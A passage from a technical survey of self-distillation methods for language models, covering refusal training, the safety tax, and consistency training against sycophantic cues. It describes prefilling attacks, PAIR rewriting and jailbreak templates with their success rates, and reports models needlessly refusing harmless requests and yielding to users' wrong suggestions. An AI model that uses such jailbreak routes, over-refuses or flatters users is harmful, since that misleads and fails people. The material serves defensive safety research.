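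Reverse KL also does little to reinforce behaviour that the student almost never shows. If the student refused one request in a thousand and the teacher refused 90% of the time, the gradient on the refusal score would be about 0.9 under forward KL and 0.009 under reverse KL.

A developer can compute either forward or reverse KL on any text, whether the teacher or the student generated it. Forward KL is the natural choice for text from the teacher, and reverse KL for text from the student.

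### The implied reward

Minimising reverse KL against a frozen teacher is a form of reinforcement learning. To see this, write the teacher as $p_0(y \mid x, c)$, then add and subtract $\log p_0(y \mid x)$ inside the divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot \mid x,c)\big) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot \mid x)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(y)\big]$$

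$$r(y) = \log p_0(y \mid x, c) - \log p_0(y \mid x)$$

Minimising the left side therefore means making the average of $r$ large while staying close to the starting model. RLHF has the same objective, but uses a trained reward model to compute $r$. Here $r$ is how much the context changes the log probability of an answer. Kara and Ersoy plotted the same quantity token by token.

In the example, the reward is $\log(0.9/0.3) = +1.10$ for refusing and $\log(0.1/0.7) = -1.95$ for complying. The untrained student's average reward is −1.03. A student that matches the teacher has an average reward of 0.79 and is also 0.79 away from the untrained student, so its reward minus its distance is zero, the highest possible value. A student that always refuses has a reward of 1.10 but a distance of 1.20, which gives a slightly lower value. Matching the teacher is optimal because the objective weights reward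 and distance equally. If the reward counted double, the best student would refuse 99.5% of the time.

The method needs no separate reward model, but it does have a reward, and whoever writes the context determines it. The model is rewarded for everything the context makes more likely, including side effects such as longer answers or, if the teacher has seen the solution, greater confidence.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, reach the same reward by assuming that the model when shown a good example (the teacher) behaves roughly as the ideal next version of the model would. They tested this on a task that requires choosing the right call to a software tool. The model solved 42% of the cases alone and 100% when shown a demonstration of the correct call. The demonstration contained the answer, which makes the 100% less impressive, but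 the researchers also read 50 of the teacher's chains of reasoning and judged all of them valid. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model (0.68 nats) than a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations did (1.26 nats).

The equivalence is exact only for reverse KL over whole answers with a frozen teacher. Practical algorithms usually compute the gradient one position at a time, which ignores how a token affects later positions. Shenfeld et al. and Hübotter et al. each tried a gradient that includes this effect and found no measurable gain.

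### Four algorithms from 2026

Four teams published on-policy algorithms in early 2026 that use the same loop with different contexts and settings.

| Algorithm | Teacher context | Teacher's weights | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDFT (self-distillation fine-tuning) | A demonstration for each request | Slow average of the student's | Forward KL in practice |
| SDPO (self-distillation policy optimisation) | An error message or a successful attempt | Slow average, or a mixture with the starting teacher | Reverse KL, or a compromise between the two directions |
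| OPSD (on-policy self-distillation) | A reference solution | Frozen | Forward KL, clipped |
| OPCD (on-policy context distillation) | A system prompt, or notes from earlier problems | Frozen by default | Reverse KL |

Shenfeld and colleagues designed SDFT to teach a model new skills without damaging its old ones. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on the same demonstrations, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

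| | Tool use, % correct | Chemistry, % correct | Old skills after tool training, average score | Old skills after chemistry training, average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.9 | 32.1 | 65.5 | 65.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 63.2 | 66.2 | 56.0 | 53.4 |
| SDFT | 70.6 | 70.2 | 65.4 | 64.5 |

The old skills include two that matter for alignment, and SDFT damaged both much less than fine-tuning did. After the chemistry training, the score for following instructions fell from 74.3 to 35.3 with fine-tuning and to 66.8 with SDFT. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the score fell from 47.9 to 36.8 with fine-tuning and to 46.5 with SDFT.

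SDFT took about 2.5 times the computation of fine-tuning and four times as long. It also depends on the model being able to learn from an example in its prompt. On the chemistry task, SDFT did worse than fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but scored four points higher with 7 billion parameters and seven points higher with 14 billion.

Hübotter and colleagues built SDPO for tasks such as programming, where a failed attempt produces an error message. The usual method for these tasks is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to one problem, a test marks each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and each answer's training signal is its mark minus the group's average. If one of eight programs passes, every token in it gets a signal of +0.875 and every token in the others gets −0.125. If all eight fail, every signal is zero and the model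 learns nothing from that problem.

SDPO instead puts the error message, or another attempt that passed, into the teacher's context and scores each token separately. In one example, a user asked for a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, then added "Don't include n." Given that feedback, the teacher lowered the probability of the few tokens that set the upper limit and left the rest almost unchanged.

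On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems, Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. The researchers trained and evaluated the models on the same problems, with half of the test cases held back during training, so these scores measure how well each method learns from practice, not how well it handles new problems. When they averaged SDPO's token scores into one number per answer, it still beat GRPO, but by less, so both the richer feedback and the finer scoring contributed to its lead.

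SDPO also worked without error messages, using only the model's successful attempts as context. Across five science and tool-use tasks and two models, it averaged 70.2%, against 66.6% for GRPO. It scored higher in seven of the ten comparisons, and a 23-point lead in chemistry with one model accounts for well over half of the average gap. With the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO on the programming problems. It also needs tests to tell right answers from wrong ones, so it still relies on outside judgement even though it doesn't use a reward model.

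In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) named their algorithm OPSD, which is also the name of the whole family of methods. Its teacher is given a worked solution to a maths problem. Qwen3-1.7B's average score on three competitions rose from 37.1% to 42.5% after 100 steps, while GRPO's best result was 37.7%. The 4B model improved only from 61.2% to 61.4% and the 8B model from 61.8% to 63.4%, both below GRPO's best. GRPO's best results use its best checkpoint for each competition, and OPSD is slightly ahead on these two larger models only if its checkpoints are chosen the same way.

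OPSD needed one answer of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000. These figures exaggerate the saving, because running the teacher on each answer also takes time. Robert and Qader cite measurements on Qwen3-8B showing that, with equal budgets, one OPSD step took 20.6 seconds and one GRPO step took 11.2. They attribute OPSD's advantage to needing fewer steps.

The algorithm closest to the original use of context distillation is OPCD, from *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) used it to train models to act as if they still had a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation. The prompts were for answering medical questions and recognising harmful content.

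| Model and task | No prompt | With the prompt | Off-policy distillation | OPCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful content | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful content | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers. Every student did better than its teacher, the untrained model given the prompt, although Snell and colleagues had treated the teacher's performance as a general upper bound. Reverse KL can raise accuracy by concentrating the student on the teacher's most probable answers, but this cannot fully explain the gains, because the off-policy students were trained with forward KL and also beat the teacher.

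In another experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote notes on maths problems it had attempted, listing lessons from them without being told whether its solutions were right. The notes raised its accuracy on new problems from 75.0% to 77.6%, and a student model trained with OPCD reached 79.7% without the notes in its prompt.

### Is it better for the student to write?

All four teams favour on-policy training, and the results mostly support them. In the programming experiment, fine-tuning on the teacher's successful answers reached 42.7%, six points below SDPO, and needed twice as many generated answers. When Shenfeld and colleagues had the same teacher write the training text, the student improved more than with ordinary fine-tuning but less than with SDFT, even when it could match the teacher's full distributions. Ye and colleagues' evidence is weaker than it appears in their table. Their off-policy baseline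 used forward KL and OPCD used reverse KL, so either the KL direction or on-policy training could have produced the difference.

Off-policy training did well in one study where the teacher could also learn. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) trained agents whose teacher saw the actions of a stronger model. Smaller models often failed to use this information at first. In the off-policy method, the teacher wrote the text, learned to complete more tasks, and was penalised for moving away from what the student would do. This method consistently beat the standard recipe of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, while the on-policy version did so only in some cases. Both versions also used a reward for completing the task, so the result is limited evidence about distillation alone, but it suggests that the teacher's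 text is easier to learn from when it resembles what the student would write.

### The remaining settings

**The teacher's weights.** A frozen teacher is stable but cannot improve. A teacher with the student's current weights improves along with it, but small errors can feed back into the next target. The usual compromise is a slow average, which updates the teacher's weights $\phi$ after each step by

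$$\phi \leftarrow \alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\phi$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, the starting weights still make up 37% of the teacher after 100 steps. On Hübotter and colleagues' programming problems, using the current weights as the teacher gave a best score of 36.1%, and training eventually broke down. A frozen teacher reached 48.8%, a slow average 49.3%, and a mixture of the current and starting teachers' predictions 50.6%. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that training diverged with the current weights, and that a frozen teacher was stable but consistently worse than a slow average. Zhao and colleagues chose a frozen teacher for stability. For alignment, a moving teacher offers a small gain but carries the risk that its standards drift with the student's.

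Training can also aim for a point between the student and the teacher. *iSDFT* (2026) proposes such a target, which limits the teacher's influence on each prediction, and treats SDFT as the extreme case where the teacher is the whole target.

Zhao and colleagues compared forward and reverse KL by training Qwen3-1.7B, which initially scored 36.7% on the 2025 AIME. After 100 steps it scored 41.1% with forward KL and 35.0% with reverse KL. Shenfeld and colleagues also got their best results from forward KL, although their theory points to reverse KL. Hübotter and colleagues used reverse KL for programming and a symmetric compromise, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, for science. Robert and Qader describe an earlier comparison on translation, summarising and arithmetic in which reverse KL gave the best performance and the least varied answers. Neither direction was best in every comparison, so a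 developer should measure the variety of answers as well as their average quality.

Training can compare the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, or only for the token that the student wrote. Qwen3 has about 150,000 possible tokens, so the full comparison for an answer of 1,024 tokens involves some 150 million probabilities for the student and as many for the teacher. Comparing only the written token saves most of the memory needed to store them. Zhao and colleagues tested both versions with Qwen3-4B, counting a problem as solved if any of eight attempts was right. The model trained with the full comparison solved 84.1% of the problems in one competition and 60.0% in another, while the model trained with the single-token version solved 82.1% and 57.3%.

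Hübotter and colleagues keep the student's 20 or 100 most probable tokens and treat all the others as one. This discards little information when the right tokens are already on that list. But if the token that begins a refusal is not on it, the loss cannot distinguish that token from the others grouped with it, and the developer may need a longer list.

Zhao and colleagues noticed that the teacher and student often differ more on stylistic words than on mathematical symbols, so stylistic words dominate the training signal. They clip the divergence by capping how much any one vocabulary entry can add to it. This kept Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from collapsing during training.

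The same cap could do harm when the largest difference is the one that matters. In the refusal example, refusing contributes 0.99 to the forward KL and complying contributes −0.19. A cap of 0.5 would make the refusal term constant, so that term would no longer affect the student. Training could then lower the loss only by making complying more probable, the opposite of what the developer wants. A developer should check which tokens reach the cap before using it on refusals.

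**Which tokens to weight.** SDFT students sometimes began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text..." even when they had been given no text, because they had copied the openings of a teacher that had one. Shenfeld and colleagues removed most of these phrases by ignoring the loss on the first few tokens, which they describe as a workaround. This suits factual questions better than refusals, where the first few tokens often determine the answer.

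Later tokens in the student's output may contribute less to training. Zhao and colleagues found no consistent benefit from letting the student generate 4,096 tokens instead of 1,024. They suggest that after a long stretch of the student's text, the teacher's next-token predictions can be almost the same as the student's, which leaves little to correct.

Robert and Qader describe two more selective schemes. One uses reverse KL on every token and adds forward KL where the teacher is uncertain, so that the student keeps several possible continuations. The other would train only on the tokens where the teacher's signal favours a correct answer, which are about half of them. Its inventors estimate that this would make the signal ten to fifteen times better, but nobody can apply it directly during training because it requires knowing whether the answer will be correct. Li and colleagues found that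 the teacher's token-level signal did not predict how well the student would do after training, so even a weighting scheme that looks sensible has to be checked by testing the trained model.

### When the context comes back

All of these losses train the student only without the context, but the context may well appear again in deployment. For example, a developer might leave the safety principles in the system prompt as a precaution, or a user might paste in similar ones.

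In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained students in 14 combinations of model and task, using the on-policy loss with reverse KL, and compared their accuracy with and without the original context. In eight of the 14, restoring the context made the student clearly worse. Before training, the system prompt raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on medical questions from 60.0% to 73.2%. After training, it lowered accuracy from 74.8% to 65.3%.

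An average can hide some of the damage, so the researchers also counted how often the student answered correctly without the context but incorrectly with it. This harm rate was 15.7% for the same model and task. It was 11.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, even though the prompt raised that model's average score.

The highest harm rate, 41.2%, comes from a game in which the player crosses a frozen lake without falling into a hole, but most of that figure could be due to chance. The model chose its moves partly at random and played each game once with the context and once without. It won 52.6% of games with the context, so if the two sets of results were unrelated, it would lose 47% of the games it had won without the context. Its overall win rate fell from 63.8% to 52.6% when the context was added, which is better evidence of harm. On the medical questions, the model always chose its most probable token,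 so random choice cannot explain the harm there.

Wang and colleagues propose adding a second term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{on}} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{sg}[p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)]\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight of the new term, and $\mathrm{sg}$ is a stop-gradient. The term pulls the student's behaviour with the context towards its behaviour without the context. In the refusal example, a student that has learned to refuse 90% of requests without the principles would also learn to refuse 90% with them. The new term requires processing each answer one more time.

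The term lowered the harm rate in 12 of the 14 combinations, and the average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 percentage points. For Llama-3.2-3B on medical questions, the harm rate fell to 1.6%, and accuracy was about 75% with or without the prompt. Training each version of the student separately to match the teacher worked less well. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy with the prompt dropped to about 66% early in training before recovering.

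Wang and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of the smaller differences may be luck. The term can also hurt performance when the student has not fully absorbed the context. In one version of the frozen-lake game, the trained student won 73.4% of games without the context and 86.5% with it. Adding the term raised the win rate without the context by only about one point and lowered the rate with it to 70.1%, because the student learned to ignore advice that it still needed.

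## Teaching refusal from the model's own safe answers

A model that answers a harmful request will often refuse the same request if the prompt begins with a reminder to refuse. Several methods from 2026 therefore assume that the model can already refuse, and that training only has to make it do so without the reminder.

Because the reminder also labels the request as harmful, a fair test leaves it out. The trained model should then refuse new harmful requests and still answer harmless ones, including those that only look dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. It should also reason as well as it did before training, since earlier kinds of safety training often made models reason worse.

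### The safety tax

The problem is clearest in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared four versions of one model in *Safety Tax*.

| Version | Reasoning accuracy, % | Harmful answers, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct, before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
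| s1.1-32B, then trained on refusals with long reasoning | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B, then trained on short, fixed refusals | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Reasoning training made the model far more willing to answer harmful questions. Safety training on 1,000 examples reversed this partly or completely, but the short refusals cost more accuracy than the reasoning training had added. Huang and colleagues call this loss the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) gives a definition that amounts to

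$$\text{tax} = \max\big(0,\; J_r(\theta_0) - J_r(\theta)\big)$$

where $J_r$ is the model's score on reasoning tests, $\theta_0$ its weights before safety training and $\theta$ its weights afterwards. The tax in the table is 7.1 points for the long refusals and 30.9 for the short ones. The idea is older than the name: *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces it to Askell and colleagues, who studied an "alignment tax" in 2021.

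One suspected cause is that the training text differs from anything the model would write itself. The long refusals came from a DeepSeek model. After training on them, a related DeepSeek model lost 1 point on graduate-level science questions, while s1.1-32B lost 7. But the related model's harmful answers also fell less, from 51% to 42%, so it may have learned less from the training.

### Fine-tuning on the model's own refusals

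If unfamiliar text causes the tax, a model should lose less when it learns from refusals it wrote itself. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this with off-policy training in *ThinkSafe*. For harmful requests, they gave the teacher the instruction "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." They added no instruction for harmless requests. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer each time, and they fine-tuned it only on the answers that Llama Guard labelled safe.

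Their mathematical argument for this starts from the share $\alpha$ of the model's ordinary answers to a request that the classifier accepts. Let $p_0^+$ be the model's own distribution restricted to those accepted answers and rescaled to add up to 1. For any other distribution $r$ over accepted answers,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p_0) = -\log\alpha + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p_0^+)$$

The first term is unavoidable if the model is to give only acceptable answers. For a model that refuses 30% of the time, it is $-\log 0.3$, or about 1.20 nats. The second term measures how much the refusals differ from the model's own, and it is zero only when $r = p_0^+$. Refusals from another model usually increase it. The instruction also increases it by changing how the model words its refusals, so ThinkSafe is closer to the original model than an outside teacher only if this effect is small enough.

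The developer could avoid the effect by sampling answers without the instruction and keeping the safe ones. Lee and colleagues tried a strict version, which kept a request only if all five sampled answers were safe. A request that the model refuses 30% of the time passes that test about once in 400 tries, so the training set consisted mostly of requests the model already handled well. Training on this set made Qwen3-8B slightly worse. A looser rule that required at least one safe answer in five would keep 83% of the requests that the model refuses 30% of the time, so the experiment doesn't show that the instruction is essential.

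ThinkSafe worked well on seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. On the HarmBench test, the share of harmful answers from Qwen3-4B fell from 38.2% to 9.6%, while its average reasoning score rose from 74.5% to 77.2%. Across the seven models, the change in average reasoning score ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 3.5 points.

The best evidence for using the model's own text is an experiment in which Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on another model's answers instead. R1-Distill-1.5B, a DeepSeek model of similar size, wrote the answers under the same kind of instruction. Qwen's reasoning score dropped by 22.6 points. R1-Distill is the weaker reasoner, but imitating it cannot fully explain the drop, because Qwen ended up about 11 points below R1-Distill's own score.

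The reasoning in the refusals also mattered. When Lee and colleagues removed it from the training text, leaving only the final refusals, R1-Distill-8B became less safe and its reasoning score fell by about 3 points. Qwen3-0.6B's reasoning score also fell, by 2 points, but the model became slightly safer.

### Scoring the model's own attempts

Fu and colleagues argue that training on fixed text causes part of the tax, even when the model wrote that text. Their on-policy method, OPSA, uses a frozen teacher and an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL divergence.

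For harmful requests, the teacher's context is the strict refusal instruction with the highest flip rate. For harmless ones, it is an instruction to help without refusing or adding warnings. The dataset contains 40,000 requests.

They trained five models and compared OPSA with the untrained models, with fine-tuning on a larger model's answers (SafeChain), and with their own reproduction of ThinkSafe. Three benchmarks measured harmful answers (HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak), two measured refusals of harmless requests (XSTest and WildBenign), and five covered mathematics, science and programming. Each cell below gives the average before training, after ThinkSafe and after OPSA.

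| Model | Harmful answers, % | Harmless requests refused, % | Reasoning score, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9 / 19.0 / 15.4 | 1.7 / 14.8 / 6.4 | 51.7 / 44.3 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2 / 13.8 / 3.9 | 0.2 / 4.6 / 11.9 | 71.4 / 67.8 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 / 1.1 / 1.9 | 0.8 / 8.1 / 6.2 | 84.0 / 83.3 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3 / 42.0 / 32.3 | 0.7 / 13.9 / 6.3 | 61.2 / 57.6 / 60.9 |
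| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8 / 10.0 / 8.8 | 0.3 / 8.0 / 4.1 | 73.0 / 71.1 / 71.8 |

Fu and colleagues combine the five safety benchmarks into one score, which is 100 minus the average rate of harmful answers and needless refusals. OPSA beat ThinkSafe on this score by 8.85 points with R1-Distill-1.5B and by 5.49 with Qwen3-0.6B, but by only 0.30 with Qwen3-8B. SafeChain scored lower than both on average. Reasoning scores fell by an average of 3.5 points after ThinkSafe and 0.4 after OPSA, although the smallest model still lost 3.7 points after OPSA.

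On-policy training may not explain the whole gain. Of the 5.49 points gained with Qwen3-0.6B, 3.36 come from fewer needless refusals on WildBenign. OPSA's teacher was instructed not to refuse harmless requests and ThinkSafe's was not, so the instruction could account for this part. ThinkSafe also lowered reasoning scores more in this comparison than in Lee and colleagues' own tests, which used different benchmarks. Fu and colleagues adjusted all of the model's weights, while Lee and colleagues used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights and is known to disturb existing abilities less.

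Lee and colleagues ran their own comparison with an on-policy method on Qwen3-0.6B. The on-policy method was about as safe as ThinkSafe and scored 1.7 points higher on reasoning, but took 37 hours instead of 3. Adding a KL term to ThinkSafe to keep answers to harmless requests close to the original model's closed almost all of the reasoning gap. The on-policy teacher used the short ThinkSafe instruction, which may have been too weak to show the on-policy method at its best.

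A third team, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), later tested both methods on three models in *EOPSA* and found OPSA safer than ThinkSafe on all three, by 4 to 23 points. But OPSA refused two to four times as many harmless requests, and the reasoning scores differed by less than a point. OPSA's safety advantage therefore looks reliable, but its lower safety tax seems to depend on the set-up.

### How deep the change goes

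To see what the teacher corrects, Fu and colleagues took 500 answers that the untrained Qwen3-0.6B had given to harmful requests. At each token, they measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the safety instruction. The divergence was highest in the first ten tokens and had faded after about thirty. It was especially high at words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly", and at formatting marks such as the asterisks that start a bold title. The divergence at these tokens was higher than at other tokens in the same positions.

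Much of this gap remained after ThinkSafe, both early and late in the answer. OPSA closed more of it, as expected, since OPSA trains the model to close it.

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of a compliant answer and has the model continue. This would get around training that changed only the opening words of an answer. The attack succeeded 53.2% of the time against the untrained R1-Distill-1.5B, 14.3% after ThinkSafe and 3.6% after OPSA. It never succeeded against Qwen3-1.7B or Qwen3-8B after OPSA. The trained models can therefore break off a harmful answer that has already begun, which suggests that training changed more than the first few words.

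Disguised requests remained a problem, and the models learned to keep refusing more reliably than they learned to recognise what they should refuse. In an attack called PAIR, another model keeps rewriting the request until it works, and OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe against it on three of the five models. With Qwen3-1.7B, at least one human-written jailbreak template succeeded for each of 159 harmful behaviours.

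Liu, Sun and colleagues tested depth more directly by limiting how much of each answer they trained on. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B resisted 54.4% of harmful requests. Training on only the first 32 tokens raised this to 80.3%. Training on 512 tokens raised it to 85.1%, but with 1,024 tokens it was slightly lower, at 82.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the first 32 tokens.

To explain the drop at 1,024 tokens, they tested whether the teacher could still bring the student's partial answer to a safe ending. The teacher succeeded less often when the student's harmful text was longer. Their method, EOPSA, therefore starts with short answers and allows longer ones once the teacher can bring at least 75% of them to a safe ending.

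EOPSA also trains on only about 2% of the tokens. In the full method, about 8% of tokens account for 80% of the KL divergence, and roughly half of that comes from differences in style or wording unrelated to safety. EOPSA keeps only tokens where the teacher's preferred word signals a change of course ("But", "Wait"), a check for risk, or a refusal. With Qwen3-1.7B, it resisted 91.2% of harmful requests, against 88.7% for OPSA, and scored 1.8 points higher on reasoning. It also halved the time spent generating answers compared with full-token training on the same data.

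Safety and style are harder to separate than this suggests. When Liu, Sun and colleagues trained the model only on function words and punctuation, the share of harmful requests it resisted still rose from 54.4% to 75.6%.

### Other ways to get a safer target

OPSA's instruction barely defines what counts as harmful. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the teacher a written safety policy instead, so that a developer can train on a new policy before anyone has collected examples. A stronger model, such as GPT-5.4, writes requests that would violate the policy. The developer keeps those where the student assigns a much higher probability to its own answer than to the teacher's, because the policy changes the answer most in these cases.

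Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 31.5% of the time before training, 19.3% when the untrained model had the policy in its prompt, and 7.0% after training with PolicyAlign. The student again did better than the prompted model, as in Ye and colleagues' experiments. This may be partly because the teacher was a slow average of the student's weights, so it could improve during training. Compliance with harmless requests fell by 5.6 points, from 94.4% to 88.8%, compared with a fall of 12.8 points after fine-tuning on written examples.

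Models are often safer in English than in languages with less training data. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference. The student is given a harmful request in a language such as Bengali. The teacher is also given the English version, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. For Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate in Swahili fell from 69.5% to 4.1%, although the training data contained no Swahili.

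When the teacher's context contained a correct refusal instead of the English request, Llama's score on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 48.2% to 18.6%. The score didn't change when the context contained the English request and the instruction.

In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) change the teacher's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, instead of its prompt. They compare the activations for 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions to find a direction associated with refusing, then add that direction to the teacher's activations at every token. This makes the teacher refuse everything, including harmless requests. To keep the student from learning to refuse harmless requests too, they train it on only 100 harmful requests and compute the reverse KL over just 50 tokens linked to refusal.

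With Qwen2.5-7B, the average attack success rate fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, and general ability stayed about the same. With Llama-3-8B, the rate fell only from 3.8% to 3.5%. The restricted loss may limit what the student can learn. A single token's term, $p\log(p/q)$, is lowest when the student's probability $p$ is $q/e$, or about 37% of the teacher's probability $q$. If the teacher begins a refusal with probability 0.9, the loss would move the student's probability only to about 0.33.

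Refusing is not always the best answer to a sensitive request. In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) try to make a model's answers more helpful without making them less safe. The model rewrites the request to bring out a legitimate need behind it, following guidelines drawn partly from John Stuart Mill's principle that only harm to others justifies restricting people. It then revises its original answer to meet that need. The researchers fine-tune the model on the original requests, paired with the revised answers that a judge model rated more helpful.

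Before fine-tuning, the judge preferred Qwen3.5-27B's revised answers on 70% of requests in one dataset and its original answers on 4%. For Mistral 7B, the judge preferred the original answers more often, 55% to 23%, because the model made little use of the rewritten requests. Fine-tuning on the revised answers improved helpfulness for most model families.

### Shared limits

Most of these experiments used small models. ThinkSafe and OPSA tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, PolicyAlign up to 14 billion and EOPSA up to 32 billion. OPSA's lead over ThinkSafe also shrank as the models grew, so results from the smallest models may be a poor guide to the largest ones. The tests mostly used single requests, whereas a real user can build up to a harmful request over many turns.

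Nearly all the results depend on automatic judges, and sometimes the training does too. Llama Guard selected ThinkSafe's training answers and then scored the trained models, so its mistakes pose the same risk here as they do for the flip rate. Qin and colleagues had two other models rescore their answers and found consistent rankings. Manoranjan and colleagues checked their judge against people on 50 comparisons, and it agreed with the majority on 76% of helpfulness judgements and 82% of harm judgements. These checks are useful, but the second leaves room for a good deal of error.

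All the methods that teach refusal also depend on refusals the model can already give. Lee and colleagues warn that ThinkSafe may fail on a model with no earlier safety training, and Qin and colleagues' method needs a model with strong safeguards in at least one language. Of the models Fu and colleagues compared, R1-Distill-1.5B had the lowest flip rates, and it still answered 25% of HarmBench requests harmfully after OPSA.

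The teacher can also lose its refusals during training. Qin and colleagues varied how quickly the teacher followed the student. With the fastest setting, attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded 35.5% of the time, compared with 10.0% when the teacher was frozen and 21.7% before training. A developer who updates the teacher, or repeats the training from a new one, has to check each time that the teacher still refuses.

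## Making answers resist pressure and disguise

Most methods for teaching refusal add something to the teacher's prompt, such as a reminder or a written policy. To make a model resist pressure, a developer can instead remove text from it, such as a user's opinion or the jailbreak text that disguises a harmful request as, for example, a film scene. Consistency training treats this text, called the cue, as irrelevant and trains the model to answer as if it weren't there.

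### Training on pairs of prompts

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, use a multiple-choice question about the effect of inflation. Option C is that it "forces households to save more", and the correct option, D, is that it discourages saving. The basic procedure has three steps:

1. The developer gives the starting model the question alone (the clean prompt) and samples an answer. The model reasons that inflation erodes the value of savings, and picks D.
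2. The developer adds the cue "THE ANSWER IS C" to make the wrapped prompt.
3. Training makes the answer from step 1, including its reasoning, more probable after the wrapped prompt.

The model already gives this answer to the clean prompt, so after training it should respond to both prompts alike. With $x$ for the clean prompt and $\tilde{x}$ for the wrapped one, the loss is

$$L_{\text{BCT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_0(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid \tilde{x}, y_{<t})\Big]$$

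This is the ordinary off-policy loss, except that the teacher now has the shorter prompt. Suppose the starting model picks C in 5% of its answers to the clean prompt and 40% of its answers to the wrapped one. The loss is lowest when the student also picks C in 5% of its answers to the wrapped prompt.

Chua and colleagues called the procedure bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). They trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 question-and-answer pairs in which the user suggests an answer, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions that the model had answered itself. The suggested answer was chosen at random, so it was sometimes right. They tested other cues on new questions and measured how much more often the model picked a particular wrong option when a cue pointed to it. For the "Are you sure?" and ordering cues, they measured how often the answer changed.

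| Cue | Before, % | After training on clean prompts only, % | After BCT, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| A wrongly answered example in the prompt | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| A black square that marked the right answer in earlier examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| An argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
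| The order of two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |

The training carried over to cues that look nothing like a user's opinion, such as the black square. It carried over better when the training cues were more varied. The average effect of the untrained cues fell by 37% when training used 64 wordings of the suggestion, and by 20% when it used one.

BCT did little to stop a faulty written argument from swaying the model, perhaps because the model copies the argument's steps. It did not reduce the effect of the order of the answer options, where no clean version of the prompt exists because the options have to come in some order. It also did not make the model's answers more consistent when the researchers reworded the question itself.

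### Matching activations instead of text

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, each of which adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Irpan and colleagues copied these numbers from the clean prompt into the model while it read the wrapped one. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying. Copying at a single layer raised the rate only to 65%.

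A developer can't do this in ordinary use, because it requires a clean version of every prompt. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead trains the model to produce similar numbers without help:

$$L_{\text{ACT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(\tilde{x}) - \mathrm{sg}\big[h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x)\big]\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the residual stream at token $t$ and layer $l$, $\theta_0$ is the starting weights, and $\mathrm{sg}$ is a stop-gradient. The average covers all layers, but only the tokens at the end that both prompts share. It includes the whole question when the user's opinion comes first, but almost no tokens when a jailbreak adds text at the end, which weakens ACT against such attacks.

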